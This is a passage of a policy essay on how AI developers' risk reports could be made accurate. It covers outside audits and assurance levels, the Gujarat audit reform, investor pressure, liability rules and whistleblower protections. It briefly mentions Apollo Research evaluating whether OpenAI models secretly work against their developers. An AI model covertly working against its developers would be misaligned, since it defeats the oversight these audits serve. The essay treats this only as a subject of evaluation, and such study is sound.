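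Jackson and Ford credit OpenAI for inviting outside investigators, but object that it chose them and decided what they could see. METR was also aware that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders after a serious incident. Financial auditors have less reason to worry about this, because listed companies must be audited.

### Levels of assurance

Readers need to know how thoroughly outsiders have checked a report. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to indicate this. The costs are the paper's own estimates and are very uncertain.

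| Level | Length | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks to a few months | One AI system, mostly by using it, and a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 | Months or longer | Some of the models' inner workings, records of decisions, past incidents and staff in several departments | Problems in areas they did not sample, secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
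| 3 | Several years | Everything, with the authority to pursue any concern | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | Everything, plus tamper-evident records, checks of the hardware and inspections at short notice | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues regard level 1 as the best that practice had achieved by January 2026. They recommend it as a minimum for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Level 3 seemed very difficult to them at the time and level 4 infeasible, but they thought heavy investment might make both possible in 2027.

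The distinction between error and fraud matters most when an audit finds no problems. Audits at levels 1 and 2 can catch careless errors but are much less likely to catch deliberate deception. At level 1, auditors take most of the company's statements at face value, much as Arthur Andersen relied on WorldCom's controls.

At level 3 and above, but not below, Brundage and colleagues insist that someone other than the audited company pay for the audit. They list insurers, a regulator-run fund and an industry-wide levy as possible sources, without choosing among them, and call for progress by the end of 2026. They also want a public body to inspect the auditors, like the one that oversees American accounting firms. Several of the contributors work for organizations that assess AI developers, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have experience of doing audits and also an interest in the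 demand for them.

### Anthropic's rules for choosing reviewers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has unusually detailed rules for outside reviewers. The reviewers must be experts on testing for dangerous abilities, and their income and reputation must not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. Neither the reviewing organization nor the people doing the work may have a financial interest in Anthropic. Anthropic picks the reviewers, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them.

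The reviewers receive the report with almost nothing removed and have 30 days to comment publicly. They may publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. Formally, this gives them more freedom than METR had in its October 2025 review or at OpenAI.

The main weakness is that Anthropic can usually decide not to have a review. The policy requires one only if a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information that an outside researcher would need, though the trust can also demand one at any time. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. In November 2026 it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not, so it could argue that a report on its current models does not require a review, even though it has told investors that the company as a whole had met the threshold. Anthropic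 also plans a yearly outside check of whether it followed its procedures, but the check will not cover the accuracy of its risk estimates.

The rules also allow friendships, though they bar reviewers who are related to, live with or are romantically involved with someone at Anthropic. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that some of those employees work from the same research center as METR. Gyges argues that accounting rules would probably disqualify METR and that Anthropic could revoke its access at will. The point about access is stronger, because METR's published criticism of Anthropic suggests that friendship has not silenced it. Still, Bruynseels and Cardinaels linked friendship to weaker oversight even among formally independent audit committee members.

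### Embedded evaluators, the accord and Illinois

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access," and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with four groups for a first phase of this work (Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Mowshowitz praises the choice of groups but says the agreements fall short of the employee-like access Altman promised.

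A dispute over access soon followed. Apollo Research was to spend four months looking for signs that OpenAI's models secretly work against their developers, according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026). Apollo's head of research complained publicly that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training." OpenAI calls this a mischaracterization. Whoever is right, the evaluators could do little except complain publicly, because the company controls what they can see.

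OpenAI presents these agreements as part of its commitments under the White House accord. The six developers that have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of the year will choose those auditors themselves. The auditors may start work before they know what to check, because the minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later.

Illinois has gone further by making audits compulsory. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). But audits were also compulsory in Gujarat under the old system, and many of the audit reports were false. The value of the Illinois audits will depend on whether developers can choose lenient auditors and whether anyone checks the auditors' work.

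### AI audits measured against the Gujarat reform

The table compares the main arrangements with the four changes that the researchers made in Gujarat.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | Who checks the checker's work | Is pay tied to accuracy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | Almost nobody | No |
| Gujarat, new system | Random assignment | A common fund | Engineering colleges repeat 20% of readings | Yes, from the second year |
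| American financial audits | The company's audit committee | The company | A public board inspects a sample | No, but the board can punish bad work |
| METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports | Anthropic | No fee, under METR's usual policy | No regular check | No |
| METR's report on four developers | METR, with each company's consent | No fee, under METR's usual policy | No regular check | No |
| Hugging Face investigation | OpenAI | No fee, but free use of OpenAI's models | No regular check | No |
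| Anthropic's rules for full reviews | Anthropic, with the trust's approval | Not specified | Not required | No |
| Proposed level 3 audit | Accredited auditors, with rules against shopping for a lenient one | Someone other than the developer | An oversight body can inspect the audit | No |

METR refuses fees, so it avoids one of the pressures that Gujarat's auditors faced. But it needs access to models and records to do its work, and a developer can withhold that access as easily as a plant could withhold a contract. A common fund would not solve this problem unless evaluators also had a right to see what they asked for. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors who meet an unjustified refusal should assume the worst and say so, as financial auditors may do, which would give developers a reason not to withhold information.

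Developers could adopt repeat checks now. For example, a second group could receive a random fifth of the records that METR used and reach its own conclusions without seeing METR's. The two groups could quickly settle whether a filter was on, whether a test used the model's full ability or how many people answered "no" in a survey, although they might disagree for years about the chance of a catastrophe without anyone learning which was right. A fund could tie part of the auditors' pay to getting such quickly checked facts right, as the Gujarat researchers did with pollution readings.

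Random assignment would be harder because there are so few qualified evaluators. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people evaluate the safety of frontier AI full-time, most of them at a handful of nonprofits and government institutes, and many experts own shares in a developer. Random assignment would often send the same groups back to the same companies, but it would still stop a developer from replacing an evaluator whose findings it disliked.

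## Investor pressure

AI developers can choose their evaluators and limit what those evaluators see, but they need investors' money, so investors can demand better risk reports. Investors can put a request to a shareholder vote, sell their shares or refuse to buy new ones.

Investors want different things. Some press companies to disclose more about their risks. Others care whether the disclosures are true, and a few make money by exposing false ones. Many mainly want good news. Suppose some shareholders of a chemical company ask for a report on flood risk, while others sell at any sign of trouble. The managers can satisfy both groups with a long report concluding that the plants are safe, even if they are not.

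### Shareholder proposals on climate risk

A shareholder proposal is a request to a company, often for a report on some danger, that shareholders vote on at the annual meeting. Proposals are not legally binding, but companies can feel pressure to take them seriously, as Attanayake (2026) notes in *SEC Move Would Make it Harder for Shareholders to Push Companies*. Most fail, but in 2017, 63% of ExxonMobil's shareholders backed a request for a report on climate risk. The company had opposed the proposal but then agreed to publish the report.

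Flammer, Toffel and Viswanathan (2021), in *Shareholder activism and firms' voluntary disclosure of climate change risks*, tested whether shareholder proposals increase disclosure even though most are voted down. They studied 265 large American companies between 2010 and 2016. CDP, a nonprofit, asks such companies every year about three kinds of climate risk: new regulation, physical damage, and other effects such as harm to reputation. On average, companies disclosed 2.2 of the three. In the year after an environmental proposal, that number rose by about 0.1, or 4.6%, which is roughly one additional kind of risk disclosed for every ten proposals.

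The researchers compared each company with itself over time, but investors might still have targeted companies that were already about to disclose more. So the researchers looked at investors who sent the same proposal to at least five companies in one season, since these investors were probably not reacting to anything specific to one company. The estimated effect was about 0.35, more than three times larger than the original estimate but less precise.

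Proposals from pension funds and other institutions that hold shares for years seemed to have the largest effect, while those from short-term institutions had none. Managers may be more willing to admit a weakness to a shareholder who is unlikely to sell. But the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

Admitting risk may hurt a company's share price less than some managers expect. In 248 cases where a company disclosed climate risks after a proposal, its shares gained about 1% over the surrounding 21 trading days, after adjusting for market movements. Flammer and colleagues conclude that investors value openness, but the gain may instead reflect that companies with reassuring answers were more willing to disclose them.

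Boone and White (2015) found a similar effect from institutional ownership. Companies with more institutional owners disclosed more, and more analysts followed them. The study compared companies on either side of the cutoff between two share indexes, the Russell 1000 for the largest American companies and the Russell 2000 for the next largest. Index funds buy shares in proportion to a company's weight in its index, so a company at the top of the Russell 2000 attracts more of their money than a nearly identical one at the bottom of the Russell 1000.

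Both studies measure how much companies disclose, not how accurate the disclosures are. In the climate study, a company would raise its count by adding a vague answer about storms, but not by correcting a storm estimate that was ten times too low.

### Saying more without committing to more

American listed companies must describe their main risks in their annual reports, and many use wording that would fit almost any business. A warning like "Severe weather could disrupt our operations" can hardly be wrong. Investors could check a more specific warning, such as "A flood at our Houston plant would stop 40% of our chlorine production for six weeks", against later events.

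Hope, Hu and Lu (2016) measured this difference by counting how often companies' risk statements named particular places, organizations, dates and amounts. Share prices reacted more strongly to reports with more specific statements, and analysts were better able to judge those companies' risks. Readers also have a better chance of detecting a false statement when it is specific.

Pressure to disclose does not reliably produce such statements. Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2022) used a language model to analyze reports by companies that had publicly endorsed voluntary recommendations on climate disclosure. They concluded that the endorsements were mostly "cheap talk" and that the companies tended to choose less important information to report.

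Flammer has since written that compulsory disclosure would probably do more than shareholder activism to improve the quantity and quality of what companies publish. It would also make companies easier to compare. Flammer recommends that long-term investors both file proposals and lobby for compulsory rules.

### How short sellers profit from false reports

A short seller borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back later at a lower price. Someone who sells a borrowed share at $100 and buys it back at $60 makes $40, minus the fee for borrowing it. If the price rises to $150, the short seller loses $50. Short sellers therefore have a reason to look for companies that overstate profits or understate risks, and to publicize what they find. They also have a reason to exaggerate, because they profit if other investors believe the bad news, even if it is false.

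The best-known evidence on short sellers' influence comes from a trial by the SEC. US rules used to restrict short selling while a share's price was falling. From 2005 to 2007, the SEC lifted these restrictions for a third of the companies in the Russell 3000, a broad share index. It ranked the companies by trading volume and chose every third one (HKUST, 2017), so the selection was close to random.

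*Short Selling and Earnings Management* (Fang, Huang and Karpoff, 2016) compared the companies that had become easier to short with the rest of the index. During the trial, abnormal accruals fell at these companies, and they were less likely to beat their earnings targets by a tiny margin, which can be a sign that managers have adjusted the figures. Both measures returned to their earlier levels when the trial ended. A gradual trend that coincided with the trial would probably not have reversed then.

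Companies in the trial were also more likely to be caught for frauds that had begun before it started. The trial could not have caused those frauds, so the increase probably came from better detection. In the Carlson School's *In Short, Investors Can Help Keep Firms Honest*, Fang said that the SEC, which had set up the trial to study trading, was "definitely surprised" by the effect on reporting.

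Many researchers have reused the trial to study other outcomes, a practice that Heath and colleagues (2023) warned produces false findings. For example, Christensen, Liao and Ouyang (2021), in *Can Short Sellers Constrain Opportunistic Non-GAAP Reporting?*, used it to study profit measures that companies define for themselves. If researchers test 20 unrelated outcomes that a trial did not affect, using the usual 5% standard, the chance that at least one will look significant is 64% (1 − 0.95^20).

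That warning applies less to early studies of the trial than to later ones, but a second criticism applies to all of them. Black, Desai and colleagues (2023) re-examined the trial's indirect effects in *The SEC's Short-Sale Experiment* and showed that a researcher's choice of companies and statistical method can produce a significant result even when no real mechanism is behind it. They want researchers to confirm how a trading rule could have changed a company's behavior before crediting the rule with the change. Abnormal accruals are also a poor measure of dishonesty. The trial therefore suggests that the threat of exposure makes accounts more honest, but the evidence is weaker than its near-random design would normally provide.

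Short sellers are also poorly placed to correct an estimate of a rare disaster. Suppose a developer reports a 0.1% yearly chance of a catastrophe that would make its shares worthless, and a short seller has good evidence that the chance is 1%. A $100 bet against the shares would pay $100 in one year out of a hundred, or $1 a year on average. If borrowing the shares costs $3 a year, the bet loses money on average even though the short seller is right. It could pay off before a catastrophe only if other investors came to believe the higher estimate.

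Short sellers have more to gain from a false statement if someone can disprove it within months, such as a claim that a safety filter was running. They can act only if a company's shares trade freely, and Anthropic's have done so only since November 2026.

### Pressure to report good news

WorldCom's managers falsified the company's accounts to meet growth targets they had promised investors. Milder versions of this behavior seem common. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed about 400 finance executives, and 78% said they would give up economic value to report smoother profits. More than half said they would delay a very profitable project if starting it meant missing the quarter's earnings target.

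Many executives in one survey believed that investors regard a company with smooth profits as less risky. Smoothing profits can therefore understate risk. A company that earns $2 million one year and $14 million the next looks safer if it reports $8 million both times. The survey asked what executives would do, not what they had done, and much of what they described, such as cutting spending on advertising or maintenance, is legal. But they had little reason to invent answers that made them look bad.

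The same pressure can discourage managers from disclosing risks. Flammer and colleagues point out that the harm from disclosing a climate risk, such as investors selling their shares, tends to come quickly, while the benefits may take years. Managers who worry about the next quarter will give the harm more weight.

A company that will soon need more money has an especially strong reason to please investors. The banks with the least capital gave the most optimistic risk estimates. Anthropic will probably have to ask investors for patience during its first years as a listed company, while it spends billions more than it earns, according to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026).

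News about an AI developer's models can please investors even when it is bad for everyone else. In November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, which its own safety policy treats as a danger. An investor could read this as a sign that the company would soon build better products. A developer under pressure from both sides might overstate its models' abilities to investors and understate them to regulators. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did either, but comparing what a developer tells investors and regulators would be an easy way to look for errors in both accounts.

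### Proposals at Alphabet and other technology companies

In June 2026, Alphabet's shareholders voted on a request for a report on how governments use Google's cloud and AI services. More than 40 investors backed the request, as Nolan (2026) reports in *World’s largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight*. They wanted to know how gaps in the company's oversight could lead to surveillance, censorship or the targeting of individuals. One of their main questions was whether Google can see how a government uses its technology after the sale. This affects the accuracy of risk assessments because even an honest company cannot report misuse it is unable to see.

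Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the largest in the world, supported the shareholder proposal at Alphabet against management's wishes. The investors behind the proposal managed $1.15 trillion, but they directly held only about $2.2 billion of Alphabet's shares, or 0.05% of the company. They did not expect to win, since Alphabet's founders hold a majority of the votes, but they hoped the pressure would lead the company to review its practices, as proposals on climate risk seem to have done elsewhere.

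Other investors have focused on whether AI will be profitable. In November 2026 the SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, filed proposals at Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. The group asked each company to disclose how much revenue its AI products bring in and how much it would need to justify its spending, according to its *Artificial Intelligence*. Better disclosure would help investors judge the risk of a financial loss, but not the risk that a model helps someone make a weapon.

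Shareholders have also sued. Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* describes a recent case in which the plaintiffs allege that Alphabet's directors ignored signs that the company was misleading the public and unlawfully training its models on creative works, images and voice recordings. They say this has exposed Alphabet to a wave of costly lawsuits. Like the proposals about revenue, the case concerns financial harm to the shareholders themselves.

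Average support for shareholder proposals in the United States rose to 27.9% in 2026, the highest in recent years, but investors filed fewer of them, as Randall (2026) reports in *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low*. Filing may soon become harder, because on September 16 the SEC (2026) proposed to rescind Rule 14a-8, which requires companies to put qualifying proposals to a vote. The SEC argues that the rule exceeds the agency's legal authority and intrudes on state law. If it is rescinded, what shareholders may propose would depend on state law and each company's own documents.

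The SEC also wants to abolish the filings that investors use to publish their arguments to fellow shareholders without formally seeking their votes. Companies could still choose to accept shareholder proposals, as Microsoft has agreed to do through 2027 (Holloway, 2026, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*). But managers with a lot to hide would have the least reason to do the same.

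### Demands before Anthropic and SpaceX sold shares

Investors have more leverage when a company is about to sell them shares, because they can refuse to buy. In October 2026 Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, wrote to Anthropic urging it to pause its planned share offering until it had resolved concerns about its governance, safety and pace of work (Law360, *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*). Levine oversees city pension funds that pay benefits to more than 750,000 people. Anthropic opened talks with him after receiving the letter, according to La República's *Anthropic inicia conversaciones con el Contralor de Nueva York* (2026).

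The SOC Investment Group asked three of the banks arranging Anthropic's share sale, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley, to postpone it. In November it also urged pension funds to be cautious about buying. It had made a similar appeal before SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, sold shares in June, and had raised concerns with the SEC about SpaceX's accounting and disclosures. Both sales went ahead. SpaceX raised $75 billion, Anthropic raised more, and Anthropic's shares jumped on their first day of trading, as CBS News reported.

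Anthropic warned these buyers of "existential risks to humanity" in a prospectus with more than 90 pages on risks, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. That frankness is hard to interpret because a company reduces its legal exposure by listing every danger it can think of. Buyers would learn more from a probability or a list of past safeguard failures. The strong demand could mean that buyers thought a catastrophe very unlikely, that they gave little weight to general warnings, or that they did not expect to bear much of the loss.

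Disclosing risks may also expose a developer to criticism. Levine asked Anthropic to answer concerns that the company itself had raised, and might have found less to object to in a developer that had said less about its dangers. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors its position on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action." If investors and politicians treat the developer that reports most about its risks as the riskiest, other developers will learn to report less.

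### How much of the harm shareholders would bear

Levine argued that a catastrophic accident after Anthropic's IPO could badly damage its share price, according to 金融界's *纽约市主计长莱文致信Anthropic首席执行官，要求充分解决AI安全与治理问题前暂停IPO* (2026). That risk gives shareholders a reason to want accurate reports, but a weaker one than the public has, because shareholders can lose no more than they invested.

Suppose a developer is worth $2 trillion, the value Anthropic expected its offering might give it, and has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $20 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $20 billion a year, but shareholders would bear at most $2 billion of it. A safeguard that removed the danger for $5 billion a year would be worthwhile for the public but not for the shareholders. If an accurate risk report would lead regulators to require that safeguard, the shareholders would be $3 billion a year better off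 with a report that understated the danger.

Investors deciding whether to buy shares want an accurate public report because it protects them from paying too much. Once they own the shares, an unexpected admission of danger costs them money. They would still want to know the truth privately, since they could then sell before anyone else found out. Investor pressure for accurate public reports is therefore likely to be strongest before a share sale and weaker afterward.

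Large pension funds have a different reason to want accurate risk reports, because they own small pieces of much of the economy. The New York City funds had $330 billion at the end of August. At the time of Levine's letter, the city had less than $10 million invested in Anthropic, according to 华尔街见闻's *报道：纽约市主计长敦促Anthropic暂停推进IPO*. A catastrophe that cut the value of all the funds' investments by a tenth would cost them $33 billion, more than 3,000 times the Anthropic stake. Such a fund should want an accurate report even if the report halved Anthropic's share price.

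Two incentives can discourage investors from pressing for accurate risk reports. A fund that pays experts to examine a developer's report bears the whole cost, while every other investor shares the benefit, so each has a reason to wait for someone else to do it. Pension funds also own shares in chipmakers and cloud companies whose share prices depend on optimism about AI, and a frightening report from one developer could lower the value of all these holdings.

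Share prices reflect the risk of the worst catastrophes least, because an investor can profit from correctly predicting a company's bankruptcy but not from correctly predicting human extinction. Traders therefore have no financial reason to find out whether a developer's estimate of extinction risk is too low, and a high share price is no evidence that the estimate is right.

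## Penalties for false reports and protection for employees who speak up

Investors have little financial reason to correct some risk estimates, but laws that punish false statements can give companies a financial reason to correct them. A penalty deters false statements only if someone is likely to discover them. Employees are often the first to know when a statement is false, so some laws also protect or reward those who speak up.

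### The expected cost of a false report

A company deciding whether to publish a false report can compare what it would gain with the expected penalty:

expected penalty = chance of getting caught × penalty if caught

Suppose an AI developer learns that one of its safety filters has been off for months. If it hides the failure until a customer has signed a contract, it makes an extra $30 million, which it keeps even if the truth comes out later. The penalty is $50 million and the chance of getting caught is one in three. The expected penalty is about $17 million, so a company that cares only about money hides the failure. It would make more money by disclosing the failure if the penalty were above $90 million or the chance of getting caught were above 60%.

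Dyck and colleagues estimate that one in three corporate frauds comes to light in normal times, with a likely range of 24% to 45%. The penalty in the example would have to exceed $125 million if 24% of frauds come to light, while $67 million would be enough if 45% do.

Shareholders pay for a company's fine, while the manager who hid the problem may already have collected a bonus. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act therefore includes personal penalties for executives who willfully certify a false financial report: a fine of up to $5 million and up to 20 years in prison. Bernard Ebbers, WorldCom's chief executive, received a 25-year sentence for his part in the company's fraud.

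If the law punishes managers only for statements they know to be false, they may be safer not looking for bad news. A law that also punishes carelessness gives them a reason to check.

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) extends this reasoning to people who report their own violations. They need a lighter penalty than those who get caught, or they have no reason to confess. If the developer in the example would pay $50 million either way, it does better to stay silent, which costs it $17 million on average. It does better to confess if confessing costs $16 million. This discount barely weakens the deterrent, because a developer considering a violation now expects to pay $16 million instead of $17 million. The regulator also saves the expense of catching those who confess.

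### Companies that admitted weak controls

American companies that admit to weak financial controls, as Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires, do not seem to get such a discount. Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, looked at companies that later restated their accounts because of errors linked to weak controls. All of them should have reported a weakness when they published the faulty accounts, but only 32.4% did, and that share fell over time.

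Companies were less likely to report their weaknesses if they needed outside capital, were larger, or paid their auditors more for non-audit work. Companies that had recently changed their auditor or managers reported more often. Rice and Weber point out that the reports omitted weaknesses even though auditors had to check them. Some of the companies that didn't report their weaknesses may not have known about them, so the low figure does not prove that most of these companies lied.

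*Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?* (Rice, Weber and Wu, 2015) examined what happened to companies after a restatement. The sample contained 659 companies, according to the American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404*. Of these, 134 had reported a material weakness before restating and 525 had not, though 314 of those 525 admitted to one when they restated.

The companies that had given a warning fared no better than the others, and usually worse:

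| Consequence of the restatement | How much more likely if the company had warned of weak controls |
|---|---|
| Action by the SEC | About 6% |
| A class-action lawsuit | 5% to 10% |
| Replacement of the chief executive or chief financial officer | 15% to 26% |
| A change of auditor | 6% to 9% |

The researchers allowed for the size and duration of the errors and for the stock market's reaction. The pattern also held among companies with signs of deliberate misreporting. Rice and colleagues suggest that a company that has reported a weakness cannot plausibly claim later that it did not know about it, so the admission gives the SEC and shareholders' lawyers evidence they would otherwise have to find. The evidence was weaker for SEC action than for the other consequences.

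These results may exaggerate how much companies were harmed by reporting a weakness. Those companies may have had worse problems than the researchers could measure. The study also left out companies that reported a weakness, fixed it and never had to restate their financial statements, and these may have benefited the most from reporting. Still, the study provides no evidence that regulators or courts punished companies for failing to report weaknesses, and the law would need such punishment to work as Congress intended.

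### Candor or boilerplate

If investors sue, a company can cite a vague warning in its defense, but the investors can use a specific admission, such as "Our safeguards failed in March", as evidence. Publishing a probability is also risky for the company. If it reports a 0.1% yearly chance of a disaster and the disaster happens the next year, a jury may decide that it lied, although one event would not prove that the estimate was dishonest. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise against publishing the estimate.

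In *In re Alphabet* (2021), a federal appeals court let shareholders proceed with a claim that Google's parent company had warned of possible privacy and security problems without disclosing that it had already discovered one. Alphabet later settled for $350 million without admitting wrongdoing. The case gives companies a reason not to describe a known failure as only a possibility.

Liability is therefore most likely to improve statements about past or present facts, such as whether a filter was on. It may make forecasts vaguer, which would make it harder for outsiders to check whether a company's estimates are well calibrated.

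### Who exposes corporate fraud

A higher penalty achieves little if nobody finds the false report. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles on each case to identify who first exposed the fraud. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal, not Sherron Watkins, the employee usually described as the company's whistleblower.

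| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Financial analysts | 14% |
| News media | 13% |
| Regulators other than the SEC | 13% |
| Outside auditors | 10% |
| The SEC | 7% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Law firms | 3% |

The table omits some other groups, including short sellers. When the researchers gave more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements, the media's share rose to 24%.

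Employees probably did more than the 17% suggests, because some may have secretly tipped off the journalists or analysts who got the credit. Employees come across evidence in their normal work, while outsiders have to search for it. This advantage is probably greater at an AI developer, where the most important evidence is internal test records and models that the public never sees.

All 216 cases came to light, and nobody knows who could have exposed the frauds that stayed hidden. The companies settled without a verdict, so some cases may have involved serious mistakes rather than deception. That difference matters less for Dyck and colleagues' question, which was how bad governance comes to light.

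In 45% of the cases that employees exposed, the employee did not come forward by name. Among those who did, 82% alleged that the company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties. This figure relies on the employees' own accounts. It also includes only people who decided that speaking up was worth the risk, and those who stayed silent may have expected worse treatment.

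Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's new legal protections for employees led more of them to expose fraud. The sample ends in 2004, so it could show only the protections' early effects. The share of fraud cases that auditors exposed rose from 6% to 24% after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, probably in part because new rules gave auditors more responsibility for finding fraud.

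### Complaints made inside the company

*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analyzes nearly two million reports from internal complaint systems that one provider ran for more than 1,000 American companies. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires these systems.

Most of the reports had little to do with the accuracy of public statements. About 55% concerned personnel matters such as harassment, 16% business integrity and 8% workplace safety. Only 0.7%, fewer than 14,000 reports, concerned accounting and finance. Employees may still have revealed relevant problems under other headings, since the business integrity category includes falsified company records.

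Companies that received more reports later had fewer government fines and serious lawsuits, and paid less in both. *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), the researchers' summary of an earlier draft, reports that a one-standard-deviation increase in use of the system was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and 20.4% less paid in settlements. Lawsuits should have risen if more reports simply meant more wrongdoing. The researchers attribute the result to managers learning about problems early enough to fix them.

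Good managers might also encourage complaints and, for unrelated reasons, face fewer lawsuits. Companies with higher abnormal accruals used their reporting systems less. That could mean that complaints discourage manipulation, or that managers who manipulate accounts don't advertise the hotline. Fewer lawsuits also don't prove that reports became more accurate, since a company could settle a complaint without disclosing it.

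A board could use these findings to interpret its own figures. If a large AI developer received no internal safety complaints for a year, its directors should suspect that employees distrust the complaint system before concluding that the staff have no concerns.

### Rewards for whistleblowers

Under some American laws, people can be paid for reporting wrongdoing. Under the False Claims Act, someone who exposes a fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of the money it recovers. The successful claimants in the study of 216 frauds collected an average of $46.7 million.

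Health care companies receive much of their revenue from the government, so their employees are more likely to qualify for rewards. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care but only 14% in other industries. The gap remained after Dyck and colleagues controlled for several differences between industries. Health care may differ in other ways, but the study's evidence for rewards is stronger than its evidence for legal protection alone.

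Since 2010 the SEC has run its own whistleblower award program for violations of securities law. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), a person who volunteers original information that leads to more than $1 million in penalties receives 10% to 30% of the money collected. If a company paid a $20 million penalty, the award would be $2 million to $6 million. The SEC pays awards from a fund financed by violators' penalties, so they cost taxpayers nothing directly.

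A percentage-based award gives an employee a reason to wait while a fraud grows, so the SEC can reduce awards for unreasonable delay, as it did eight times in fiscal 2025. It can also pay more to someone who first used the company's internal complaint system, which matters because rewards may draw complaints away from those systems. Stubben and Welch found that accounting complaints made up a smaller share of internal reports after the SEC's program began.

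The SEC awarded just over $60 million to 48 people in fiscal 2025, down from $255 million the year before, according to the law firm Outten & Golden (2026). It received about 27,000 tips, though two people sent about 12,000 of them. Awards are too rare to count on, and they depend on the money the agency collects. One whistleblower saved the staff considerable time but received nothing because the SEC had collected nothing.

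An employee of an AI developer could earn an SEC award by exposing a false statement to investors. But exposing a dangerous omission from a safety report would qualify only if the omission also broke securities law, so an award is least certain for reporting harms that would fall mainly on people outside the company.

### Fines for false statements about AI risk

California's SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or about how they manage those risks. Large developers also may not misrepresent whether they are following their own safety frameworks. The ban covers voluntary risk reports as well as the documents the law requires.

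A developer has a defense if it made a statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. Because sincere belief alone is not enough, developers have a reason to check their evidence. But courts have not settled how much checking is reasonable. A developer might have to confirm that its filters run on every platform where people use its models, or it might be allowed to rely on its engineers' assurances.

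The maximum fine for a large developer is $1 million per violation, and only California's attorney general can seek it. New York's RAISE Act has a similar ban, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

These fines are tiny compared with what a frontier developer might gain from a false report. If the chance of getting caught is one in three, the expected fine for a first violation is at most about $333,000. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. Avoiding a one-day delay to a new model could be worth many times the fine.

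The EU's AI Act allows much larger fines. A company that answers a regulator's request with misleading information about a general-purpose model can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue. For a company making $67 billion a year in revenue, roughly Anthropic's recent pace, the maximum would be about $2 billion.

The American laws may still deter false reports in other ways. A finding that a developer lied about a catastrophic risk could drive away customers, help investors sue and prompt stricter laws. But SB 53 lacks the discount that Kaplow and Shavell recommend. It bases the fine on how serious the violation is and does not promise a lower one to a developer that finds and corrects its own false statement.

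### Legal protection for AI developers' employees

*Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public* (Burga, 2024) describes a letter in which current and former employees of the two companies warned about the dangers of advanced AI. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because they focus on illegal acts, and many AI risks were not yet regulated. An employee who thought a model was dangerous might therefore have had no violation to report.

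SB 53 partly fills this gap. A developer may not punish an employee for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, if the employee has reasonable cause to believe the danger exists. The employee may go to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting system, give each person who files a report monthly updates, and share the reports and responses with officers and directors every quarter.

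The protection has important limits:

- It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A contractor who noticed that Anthropic's filters were off would not have qualified.
- A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An employee worried about a smaller failure has to show that it could lead to something that large, or that the company broke the law.
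- It does not protect someone for talking to a journalist or an outside evaluator such as METR.

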